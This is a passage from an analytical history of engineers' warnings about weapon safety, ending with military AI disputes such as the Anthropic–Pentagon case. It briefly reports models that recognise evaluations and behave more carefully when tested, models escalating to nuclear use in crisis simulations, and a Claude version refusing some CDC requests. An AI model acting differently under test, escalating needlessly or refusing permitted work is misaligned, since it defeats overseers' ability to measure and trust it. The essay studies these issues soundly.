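A sponsor can get a weapon changed without protecting the person who gave the warning. Members of Congress turned James Burton's objections into law, but the Air Force controlled his career, and two legislators said it had forced him to retire, though the Pentagon's inspector general disagreed. John Bradley's agency fired him. Peurifoy apparently received a poor rating in the year he briefed Glenn. By contrast, Richard Shay, who had insisted on a costlier repair to Polaris, received a "High Quality increase in salary", according to the National Security Archive's account.

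Shay, who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, found a fault in the Navy's missile. Bradley criticized a network that his own agency was building. People may be safer when they criticize another organization's system, although Burton's case is evidence against this, since he was an Air Force officer criticizing an Army vehicle.

### Letters, resignations and leaks

Officials could not easily ignore Fowler's letter, and they answered it with a joint study. A less famous letter had a similar effect. Weapon scientists used the name POPCORN for the risk that one weapon exploding by accident might set off others stored or carried beside it. Los Alamos had looked into this in 1960. A 1975 letter to the Atomic Energy Commission contained the warning that "there may be a problem", and a long review of how the military stored its weapons followed.

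Bradley was dismissed in response to his two-page letter. A written record can also be used to check the writer's later claims, as when GAO compared Roy Woodruff's complaint about Edward Teller with Woodruff's own earlier memorandum. Peurifoy persuaded Glenn in a half-hour conversation, but he could do so that quickly because he had years of documents to draw on.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a way to think about these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, economists had assumed that dissatisfied customers would simply buy elsewhere. Hirschman pointed out that people who feared their cars were dangerous could also join together and press the manufacturer for safer ones. Loyalty keeps dissatisfied people from leaving. Hirschman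 also worried that exit can weaken voice, because the most dissatisfied members are no longer there to complain.

Peurifoy used voice for 17 years, while Parnas combined exit with voice. Many officials leave without explaining why. Anthony Lake and three other aides who quit Henry Kissinger's staff did not publicize their reasons, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy?* (2017). Kenney, who later resigned publicly over American policy in Bosnia, said that reading Hirschman had shaped his views. Public resignation does not have to be rare. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) counts more than a hundred federal officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration.

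Parnas resigned from a panel that was still writing its recommendations. The panel accepted much of his diagnosis anyway, so his exit does not seem to have silenced the criticism. Peurifoy would have lost more by leaving, because his power over new weapons came with his job. The legal philosopher David Luban's term "operational maneuvering room", which Clark discusses, fits the discretion Peurifoy had in that job.

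Leaks worked best when a decision was already near. By the time the Washington Post wrote about the SRAM-A missile, Watkins had already taken the matter to Cheney. No similar high-level appeal preceded the interviews Bradley gave after his dismissal, and the Pentagon kept the standard computers.

### Accidents and their lessons

Because of the false alert of November 1979, NORAD's staff quickly got the test center they had been refused. Yet officials adopted Agnew's locks, Rubel's changes to Minuteman and Shay's repair to Polaris without waiting for a disaster. The old bombs and missiles stayed on alert even after the accidents at Grand Forks and Damascus.

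Accidents seem to help most when someone with the right knowledge is nearby. In December 1964 a small rocket fired by mistake in a Minuteman silo in South Dakota, and the missile's nuclear warhead fell 75 feet to the floor. The Air Force was ready to lift it out, but an official from the Livermore laboratory advised waiting for people who knew the design. A Sandia engineer worried that static electricity from the crane might cause a detonation. The crew raised the warhead in a nylon cargo net. In its report, Sandia asked that the laboratories respond to future accidents "whether requested or not".

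An accident that does little harm can also convince people that a system is safe. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how she reached her conclusions about the Challenger disaster, which she studied for about a decade. Hot gas had been damaging the shuttle's booster seals for years. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analyzed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight became a reason to accept similar damage again. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It continued because budgets and schedules pushed launches forward and because information was lost as reviews moved up the hierarchy, where day-long arguments among engineers were eventually reduced to two pages and ten minutes.

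Several Cold War episodes look similar to the Challenger case. A joint review approved the Air Force's rules for bombs on F-4 fighters despite repeated stray voltages, and the lack of earlier tracking problems reassured the Patriot technicians. Sandia staff, however, became more worried when they read reports of accidents that had not caused a nuclear detonation. One likely reason is that Stevens's safety department at Sandia existed to look for dangers and ran its own tests, while NASA's safety reviewers depended on the shuttle engineers to tell them what was serious. Roger Boisjoly, who had opposed the Challenger launch, disliked Vaughan's account of the decision for another reason, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

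Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear weapon accidents, puts more weight on organizations' interests. In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that military organizations rely on fixed routines, lose sight of their purpose by focusing on narrow measures, and contain units that pursue their own interests. The Sergeant York fits the point about narrow measures, since it met most of its specifications but barely improved the troops' protection. Lecture slides from the Brazilian university UNESP on his earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, list four reasons for his pessimism: strict discipline, conflicts of interest, obstacles to learning and the difficulty of measuring safety. Such an organization has reasons to hide its failures, even from itself. For example, the Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman dials to zeros while McNamara believed his locks were working.

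Other researchers argue that organizations can run dangerous technology safely through constant training, learning from near misses and imagining how things might fail. *High reliability organizations* (2019) compares this view with Sagan's and examines whether such organizations exist. NORAD's repairs after June 1980 offer some support for the more optimistic view, but they came only after three false alerts had reached the nuclear forces.

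Organizations may also learn the wrong lesson. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a study of what four groups learned from the sinking of the ferry Estonia in 1994, distinguishes valid lessons from publicly shared ones. At NORAD, the wrong training tape and the 46-cent chip became the shared explanations, though neither was certain.

### Who doubts a technology

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, proposed that doubt about a system depends on distance from the work of building it. The people who build the system know its weak points. Managers and users who are committed to it but do not build it have the least doubt, and outside opponents have the most. He called this low point in doubt the certainty trough.

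This describes Sandia well. Its engineers distrusted switches that their own laboratory had designed, and the officials who owned the bombs did not. It also helps explain why it is hard to get a hearing in a program office, which sits near the bottom of the trough. But people close to a technology often have a stake in its success as well as knowledge of its faults. Teller and Lowell Wood were at least as close to the X-ray laser as Woodruff, and they promoted it to the President's advisers.

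The people who use a system sometimes notice flaws that its builders miss. Lahsen found that climate scientists who built computer models were sometimes less able than users to spot the models' shortcomings. Data from Israeli crews similarly revealed the Patriot missile system's clock error.

### Powerful interests

Some warnings may have succeeded partly because they suited somebody powerful. The best example is the directors' warning about the test ban, which helped shorten the proposed treaty to well under the time Agnew himself thought the weapons would last. The warning suited both the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories. SAC also adopted the kind of launch codes that Bruce Blair had asked for, but by its own account it did so to save money on crews.

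After Peurifoy retired, officials warned that plutonium cores were dying and that weapons needed better reliability. In emails excerpted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a group critical of the weapons program, he wrote that he challenged both claims. In his view, the program's managers now thought their job was to "increase the weapon program budget and protect payroll". His old opponents could have made much the same charge against Sandia in 1974, since the laboratory stood to do the repair work he wanted.

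Two cases count against this explanation. Kennedy ordered the locks over the objections of every armed service, and the Navy paid millions of dollars for a Polaris repair it had not wanted. Almost any decision suits some official, so someone who looks for an interest afterward can always find one, such as Congress's interest in controlling the weapons in Europe or Walske's wish to avoid a scandal. A fair test would list the interested parties before the decision and predict the result.

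Readers cannot judge whether a warning is sound from the warner's interests either. Agnew appears twice in the table, and both times a President acted at least partly on what he said. The locks worked, but the laboratories have since managed for decades without the explosive tests he told Carter they needed.

### What 17 cases can support

If each of the six explanations is either true or false of a case, there are 2^6 = 64 possible combinations. Seventeen cases can fill at most 17 of them, so at least 47 are empty. No statistical method can separate the effects of the six factors when so many combinations are empty.

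The factors also often occur together. A laboratory that can char a circuit board in a test can usually design a better one, so warnings backed by physical evidence tend to include a specific repair. McCracken and Parnas had neither, so their cases cannot show which one they needed more. High rank brings access to sponsors, secret data and money for tests. During the SRAM-A dispute, a new sponsor, a leak and the end of the Cold War all came within about a year, in 1989 and 1990.

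These cases also give a distorted picture because records of failed warnings are less likely to survive. Suppose 100 engineers write warning letters and officials act on 10. If historians find all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, letters will seem to work half the time instead of one time in ten. Tom Brumleve's first memorandum on safety at Sandia was nearly lost in this way.

Hindsight changes how people read surviving documents. The commission that investigated Challenger reported that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, had called the booster's design unacceptable in 1977. But in the memorandum Vaughan found, Ray called making "no change" unacceptable and listed several fixes, some of which he later helped carry out. Of the fifteen working engineers on the call the night before the launch, the commission asked the seven who had opposed launching to testify, but none of those who had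 favored it.

Comparisons within a single dispute are more reliable than counts across the table because more of the circumstances stay the same. Sandia's engineers made the same case with the same evidence for new and old weapons. The new bombs got the safety system in less than half the time it took to get the SRAM-A off alert. The main difference was that the armed services would have had to give up money and alert bombs to repair the old weapons.

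The physicists' argument about decoys also changed little from Zeus to Safeguard. It persuaded two presidents in private but narrowly failed to persuade the Senate in public. This comparison is weaker because by 1969 the United States had a different president, the Soviet Union had many more missiles, and Safeguard was meant mainly to protect missile silos, which an imperfect defense could do.

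## Warnings about military AI, 2012–2026

Engineers traced the Patriot's failure at Dhahran to one inexact number, but they can rarely trace a neural network's errors that way, because nobody writes its rules. Developers show the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until most of the outputs are right. Since 2012 officials, engineers and AI companies have warned that such systems may fail in combat. The Pentagon's responses have ranged from issuing rules to blacklisting a supplier.

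### What militaries use AI for and how it fails

Target recognition was one of the first large military uses of AI. Developers train software on thousands of images in which people have marked objects such as missile launchers. The software then flags similar shapes in new drone or satellite pictures for analysts to check. Language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next, came later. Staff officers use them to summarize intelligence and draft plans.

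American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to synthesize intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a defense research institute. Iran used AI to track tankers and American helicopters, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Most military uses of AI are off the battlefield, in work such as medicine and logistics.

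Experts warn that the software makes more errors when conditions differ from its training data. Data from the counterinsurgency wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, are a poor guide to a war against a modern army. Even accurate software raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose it scans 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and flags 95 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of everything else. It will flag 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so fewer than one in eleven flagged vehicles will be a launcher. If analysts then rule out nine-tenths of the false alarms, about half of the remaining vehicles will still not be launchers.

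Language models also invent facts. A model with no record of a unit's location may still state a plausible one, and an officer cannot tell from the text that it is wrong.

Human checks help only if people are willing to overrule the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. The pace of the war on Iran raised the same concern. AI Frontiers counts more than 10,000 American targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. That rate alone does not show that officers approved targets without reading the files, since about 60 officers working 12-hour shifts would have been enough for two of them to spend an hour each on every target.

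Tests of AI models can mislead because some models behave differently when a task looks like a test. Evaluators at several AI companies have found remarks in models' written reasoning that the task was probably an evaluation. A Patriot computer ran the same code in a trial as in a battle, so 3,000 clean trials under realistic conditions would have supported a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent. If a language model identified 90 percent of its trials as tests and was more careful in those, only the other 300 would be informative, and the limit would rise to 1 percent. Engineers who do not know which trials the model identified cannot calculate the limit.

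### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The directive requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. Some defenses that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, are exempt from that approval.

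The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment, so the level can vary with the weapon and the mission. A revision in January 2023 kept this standard and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often a review has stopped or changed a weapon.

The Cipher Brief commentary, by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, argues that the same standard should apply to language models. Evaluators would score a model statistically on a particular task and approve it for that task alone. This would help with unfamiliar conditions, since a model approved for summarizing reports would not be used to choose targets. It would help less with models that can detect when they are being tested.

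### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

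The Google employees changed their company's policy but had little effect on the Pentagon. Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The letter was also not mainly a warning about reliability. Its signers objected to helping with the work at all, so even software that identified every vehicle correctly would not have satisfied them.

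### Nuclear launch and the crisis simulations

Officials agreed much more readily to keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A 2024 national security memorandum prohibited AI-controlled launches, according to The Cipher Brief. Late that year, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Congress called for keeping a human in the loop in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025.

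The AI Frontiers commentary argues that Biden and Xi easily agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would have considered the alternative. Political leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and there is no data from a nuclear war to train a machine on. The argument is persuasive about the final order. But a government that fears a surprise attack may automate nearly everything else, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system, which left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

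In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published simulations of nuclear crises in which language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, and no model surrendered in any of them.

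The result reached the public in a stronger form. Even AI Frontiers, which criticizes such studies, wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". But the figure counts games, and a game had about 16 turns. If the chance that somebody would first use a nuclear weapon was the same on every turn, about 17 percent a turn would be enough, since

1 − 0.83^16 ≈ 0.95.

That rate is still alarming, but twenty-one games are a small sample, and a model that treats a crisis as a game may act differently when advising a real government.

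AI Frontiers mainly objects that the study gave machines a job no government will give them, and it sees more danger in arms races, overconfident leaders and faster weapons. Hypersonic gliders, which maneuver around sensors, could cut the time available to judge an attack warning from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. In November 1979, NORAD's technicians needed about six minutes to be certain that an attack warning was false.

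The criticism is fair on launch authority but too hasty on advice. According to the commentary, a leader is most unlikely to consult an AI before a nuclear strike. Yet staff officers already use AI to synthesize intelligence and rank targets. A model's tendency to escalate could therefore affect a human briefer's advice to a president who never consults an AI.

### The test office and Deborah Hale

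The realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires depend partly on the Pentagon's independent test office, which Congress created so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would evaluate it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 and called some of its work redundant. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, less than 0.04 percent of its budget.

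Hegseth's complaint about duplication had some basis. Several Army organizations had evaluated the Sergeant York before the test office did, but their conclusions conflicted, and Weinberger relied on the test office's independent evaluation. The office still has to report on every major weapon, now with half the staff, and the weapons contain software that is harder to test.

Contractors' own safety engineers can also catch faults, but they risk their jobs when they report them. In 2022, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defense contractor, hired Deborah Hale, who had worked on software safety since 1983. The Independent's *Military contractor says she was fired for noting problem* (2025) describes her lawsuit, which concerns the Multiple Launch Rocket System. The system's software calculates the paths of artillery rockets using ordinary code, not a neural network.

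SAIC promoted Hale to system safety manager on April 1, 2023, and assigned her to review the code line by line. According to her complaint, she soon found serious safety errors that violated at least eight laws, rules or regulations. She reported them to her superiors, who did nothing, and a week later to another manager. Her supervisor then said she would be moved to a different team. On April 13 she raised the errors at a staff meeting, where a senior safety engineer confirmed her findings. The next day SAIC put her on unpaid leave and gave her four weeks to find another position in the company, but she could not find one.

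SAIC told The Independent that it "cannot comment on any litigation matters", and the Army also declined to comment. The allegations remain unproven. The court filings do not identify the errors, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous they were or whether anybody has fixed them. The timing supports Hale, because a company seldom promotes an engineer and then decides within two weeks that it has no place for her, but so far only her side has given its account. John Bradley, whose agency fired him two months after his letter about the command network, could also cite the results of a military exercise.

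### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon when it gave its warning. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

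In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the new language. On February 24 he told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that no other vendor had raised them and none would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

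Amodei refused on February 26. He gave a different kind of reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

His case against fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. A reliable enough model, with proper oversight, would remove this objection.

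Amodei's case against mass domestic surveillance was mainly ethical. He called it incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A better model would make this objection stronger. His only warning about reliability in surveillance, made in private emails, was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

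Amodei's public statement gave no error rates and described no failed trial to support the reliability warning, although his emails to the Pentagon explained the limits in terms of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also made it easier for officials to treat the two arguments as politics by presenting them together, as supporters of Safeguard could do with Daniel McCracken's list of objections in 1969. Hegseth dismissed the company's position as "ideological whims". Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called him "a liar" with a "God complex".

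### The government's reasons

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the military changed vendors.

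The officials' main argument was that the elected government, not a supplier, decides how the military fights. This argument is serious because a private company had written the two limits, and no voter or legislator had approved them. Robert Peurifoy had refused to release new weapons without Sandia's safety system, but the government had made him responsible for that decision.

Michael also warned about reliability in his four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited the company's terms, its statements to the press, and what he described as its demand for an approval role in operations. His evidence for that demand was a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company for permission if they needed an exception.

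The military had some reason to worry that Claude might refuse a task it needed done. In 2025 a commercial version had rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports cited in the litigation identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

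The technical evidence was against Michael's main claim. Anthropic cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. Anthropic could enforce the two limits only through its contract. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

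### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Lin struck down the designation under the first, a 2010 law covering the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had denied it a proper chance to respond, and that officials had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticizing them. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes.

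On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the opinion, explains that this law has a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that bad intent was unnecessary because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

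Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings conflict more on why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The judges also focused on different versions of Claude. Lin relied on the fact that an installed model cannot change. Katsas answered that the Pentagon will always need the next version, which Anthropic trains, because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. The Pentagon's tests would probably expose a new version that often refused military tasks, but they could miss a rare refusal, for the same statistical reasons that any test can miss a rare failure. That risk applies to every company's models, so replacing Claude does not remove it.

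Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a computer industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, also expects the ruling to give the government more leverage over contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). If they are right, future suppliers will have a reason not to voice doubts about reliability.

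On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November the request was still pending and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

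The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that officials were moving classified AI work to other companies' models, which had been adapted for military use. By the standard used in this history, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's warning and punished the company for its position.

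### The case for speed

The argument for adopting AI quickly is separate from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned models. The war on Iran gives this some support. Iranian crews hid missiles and drones and tried to fire them before American drones could find them, and an hour spent on analysis then can get people killed. China's military is also building AI networks to find and attack targets across land, sea, air and space.

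Amodei agreed with much of this. He called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to defending democracies, and his company had supplied the Pentagon with models for planning and cyber operations. The disagreement was only about particular military uses of AI.

AI should also be compared with people, who make mistakes too. If an analyst working with a model misidentifies fewer targets than an analyst working alone, withholding the model leads to more deaths. The Cipher Brief commentary goes further and argues that the best-performing AI is the safest, because accuracy and safety are the same goal. This is true of the errors that a better model avoids, but operators who seldom see a mistake get less practice at catching one, and they may trust the software most in conditions that are new to it.

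Experience with older software provides another argument for early use. Unlike the missile defenses that McCracken and Parnas distrusted, much military AI can be repaired during ordinary use. Staff can use it every day for logistics or for summaries they can check against the originals, find its errors while they do little harm, and move on to more dangerous tasks later.

That method works only if someone records the errors and reports them to people who can act on them. American Patriot commanders in the Gulf War declined to record errors.

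## What the record implies for AI safety researchers who advise militaries

An AI safety researcher who finds a fault in a military model is in much the same position as the Patriot engineers in February 1991, who had the right data but sent crews a message that nobody could act on. The Cold War cases suggest some ways to do better, but each has exceptions, and seventeen cases cannot prove that any of them works. The cases also don't settle whether a researcher should advise a military at all.

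### Evidence the user can check

Officials will probably take a failure on their own task more seriously than a low score on a general test. The Patriot office rewrote its software within five days of getting data from Israeli batteries in the field. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview from August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf describes a failure that any officer could understand. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She says the Israeli military used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic, and the model took a word for "payment" to mean "payload". She says people were put on a target list as a result, though somebody caught the error.

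Few researchers can stage such a demonstration, because they do not have the military's data. Staff at the large AI companies are better placed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed the companies to receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon itself can get enough data on proprietary systems to monitor them. An outside researcher can still write a test, let a unit run it on its own classified video, and ask only for the number of errors.

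A demonstration may not be enough, as Sandia found with its charred boards, but without one most officers would have little to go on, because they cannot check technical reasoning about a neural network.

A warning should also state the condition in which the system fails and the point at which users should stop relying on it. The Patriot message mentioned "very long run times" but did not specify 20 hours. Researchers with little data may hesitate to give a figure, as Sandia's engineers did, but they can honestly give an upper limit and the number of tests behind it, which officials can use.

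Officials find it easier to approve a repair than to reject a whole program, but a researcher who always offers a repair may help keep a system in service that the military should withdraw. If no repair exists, the researcher can say in the warning what users would go back to, such as the older gun in the Sergeant York case.

### An invented example: the vehicle tagger

Suppose a model tags vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. It makes no errors in 300 tests, and a unit plans to use it on 10,000 vehicles.

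By the rule of three, the tests support an error rate of at most 3/300, or 1 percent. The unit should therefore be ready for as many as

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 wrong tags.

This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. An analyst who started by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would expect about 33 (10,000 ÷ 302).

Testers would need 30,000 error-free tests to support a limit of one wrong tag in 10,000. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a scale that engineers use to grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed. On that scale, 300 error-free tests are barely enough for the second-lowest of four levels, and the highest level starts at one failure in 10,000. The comparison is rough because a tagging model is not protective equipment.

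The mix of tests matters as much as their number. If only 30 of the 300 tests showed civilian vehicles, the limit for those is 3/30, or 10 percent. If 9,000 of the 10,000 vehicles in the field are civilian, the tests do not rule out the system tagging 900 of them as military.

Then the unit replaces its daylight camera with a thermal one. Nobody has tested the model on thermal video, so the 300 tests give no limit for it. The same would be true of a new version of the model, except that testers can carry over some of the old evidence. Whenever the new version tags a vehicle wrongly, either the old version made the same mistake or the two versions disagree. So, on the same kind of video,

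new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

Testers can run both versions on 10,000 recorded vehicles without knowing the right answers. If the versions disagree on 40, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. If analysts then check those 40 by hand and find that the new version was wrong on only 10, the limit falls to about 1.1 percent. A drone that carried both cameras over the same vehicles would allow a similar comparison between daylight and thermal video.

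Shortcuts like this matter because new versions arrive quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). To support a claim of a 0.1 percent error rate from scratch within those 30 days, testers would have to run 100 tests a day without an error.

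A weak warning about the thermal camera might read:

> The model may perform worse under some conditions. Users should be careful and keep a human in the loop. An update is on the way.

A stronger one would go to the program manager, with a copy to the unit's commander:

> Version 4 of the tagging model made no errors in 300 daylight tests, but only 30 of them showed civilian vehicles. Those 30 support an error rate of at most 10 percent for civilian vehicles, and the commander has told us the unit can accept 1 percent. Nobody has tested the model with the thermal camera the unit will start using on June 1. Please keep the model off thermal video until it passes 300 tests on civilian vehicles filmed with that camera. The unit would need to supply the video, and the tests would take three days. Until then, analysts can keep tagging thermal video by hand. Please tell us by May 20 whether you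 agree and, if not, who will decide.

The weak version is true, but a unit could follow it without changing anything. The manager can check every statement in the strong version and may find a mistake, such as a thermal test that the researcher had not heard about. The manager may also refuse, but the dated letter would then be a record of what the manager knew. The 1 percent figure comes from the commander because a researcher can measure a risk but has no special authority to accept it.

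### Sponsors, protection and a written answer

A researcher should look for a sponsor before finding a flaw, because once a dispute starts, the officials who are easiest to reach are usually the ones who approved the system. Senator Glenn and Energy Secretary Watkins, who eventually sponsored Sandia, had not approved the system in dispute.

Officials change jobs, so a promise of support belongs in the contract. Useful terms would name an official outside the program to receive safety reports, let researchers attach a dissent to any approval, and settle in advance what they may publish. The public cannot tell whether the AI companies have such terms. The Intercept obtained a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement, but the government had blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The documents The Intercept received for Google and xAI had no such section.

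Even a strong sponsor may not protect a researcher, as James Burton's case suggests. The law that protects the directors of the weapons laboratories does not cover AI researchers. A researcher who can choose between posts should prefer one where the program requires their signature, as Robert Peurifoy's was required for new weapons at Sandia.

People can also speak out as a group. When Anthropic appealed against its blacklisting, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Others may still stay quiet out of fear. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026, Judge Lin noted that outside groups had described a chilling effect on open discussion about AI safety.

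A warning should be written, accurate in its details, and addressed to someone who has to answer it. Glenn Fowler and John Bradley both wrote letters, but the White House aide who received Bradley's had no duty to reply, so who receives a warning matters at least as much as the letter.

Researchers can also appeal to the Pentagon's own definition of responsible AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* quotes Hegseth defining it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" used securely and lawfully. He also said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A model that tags a bus as a missile launcher does not meet this definition. Officials will be hostile to an argument that a model should refuse certain missions. Researchers who want to make both arguments would probably do better to put them in separate letters,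 although David Parnas kept politics out of his essays and the missile defense program still continued.

### Whether to advise at all

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that researchers should work with governments on these risks, because militaries are adopting AI anyway and diplomats cannot limit what they have no way to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for neural networks, and only people who understand the models can build one. Fujimoto and Benz also worry that if a government cannot explain why its AI attacked something by accident, or promise that it won't happen again, its rivals will have less reason to believe that the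 attack was a mistake.

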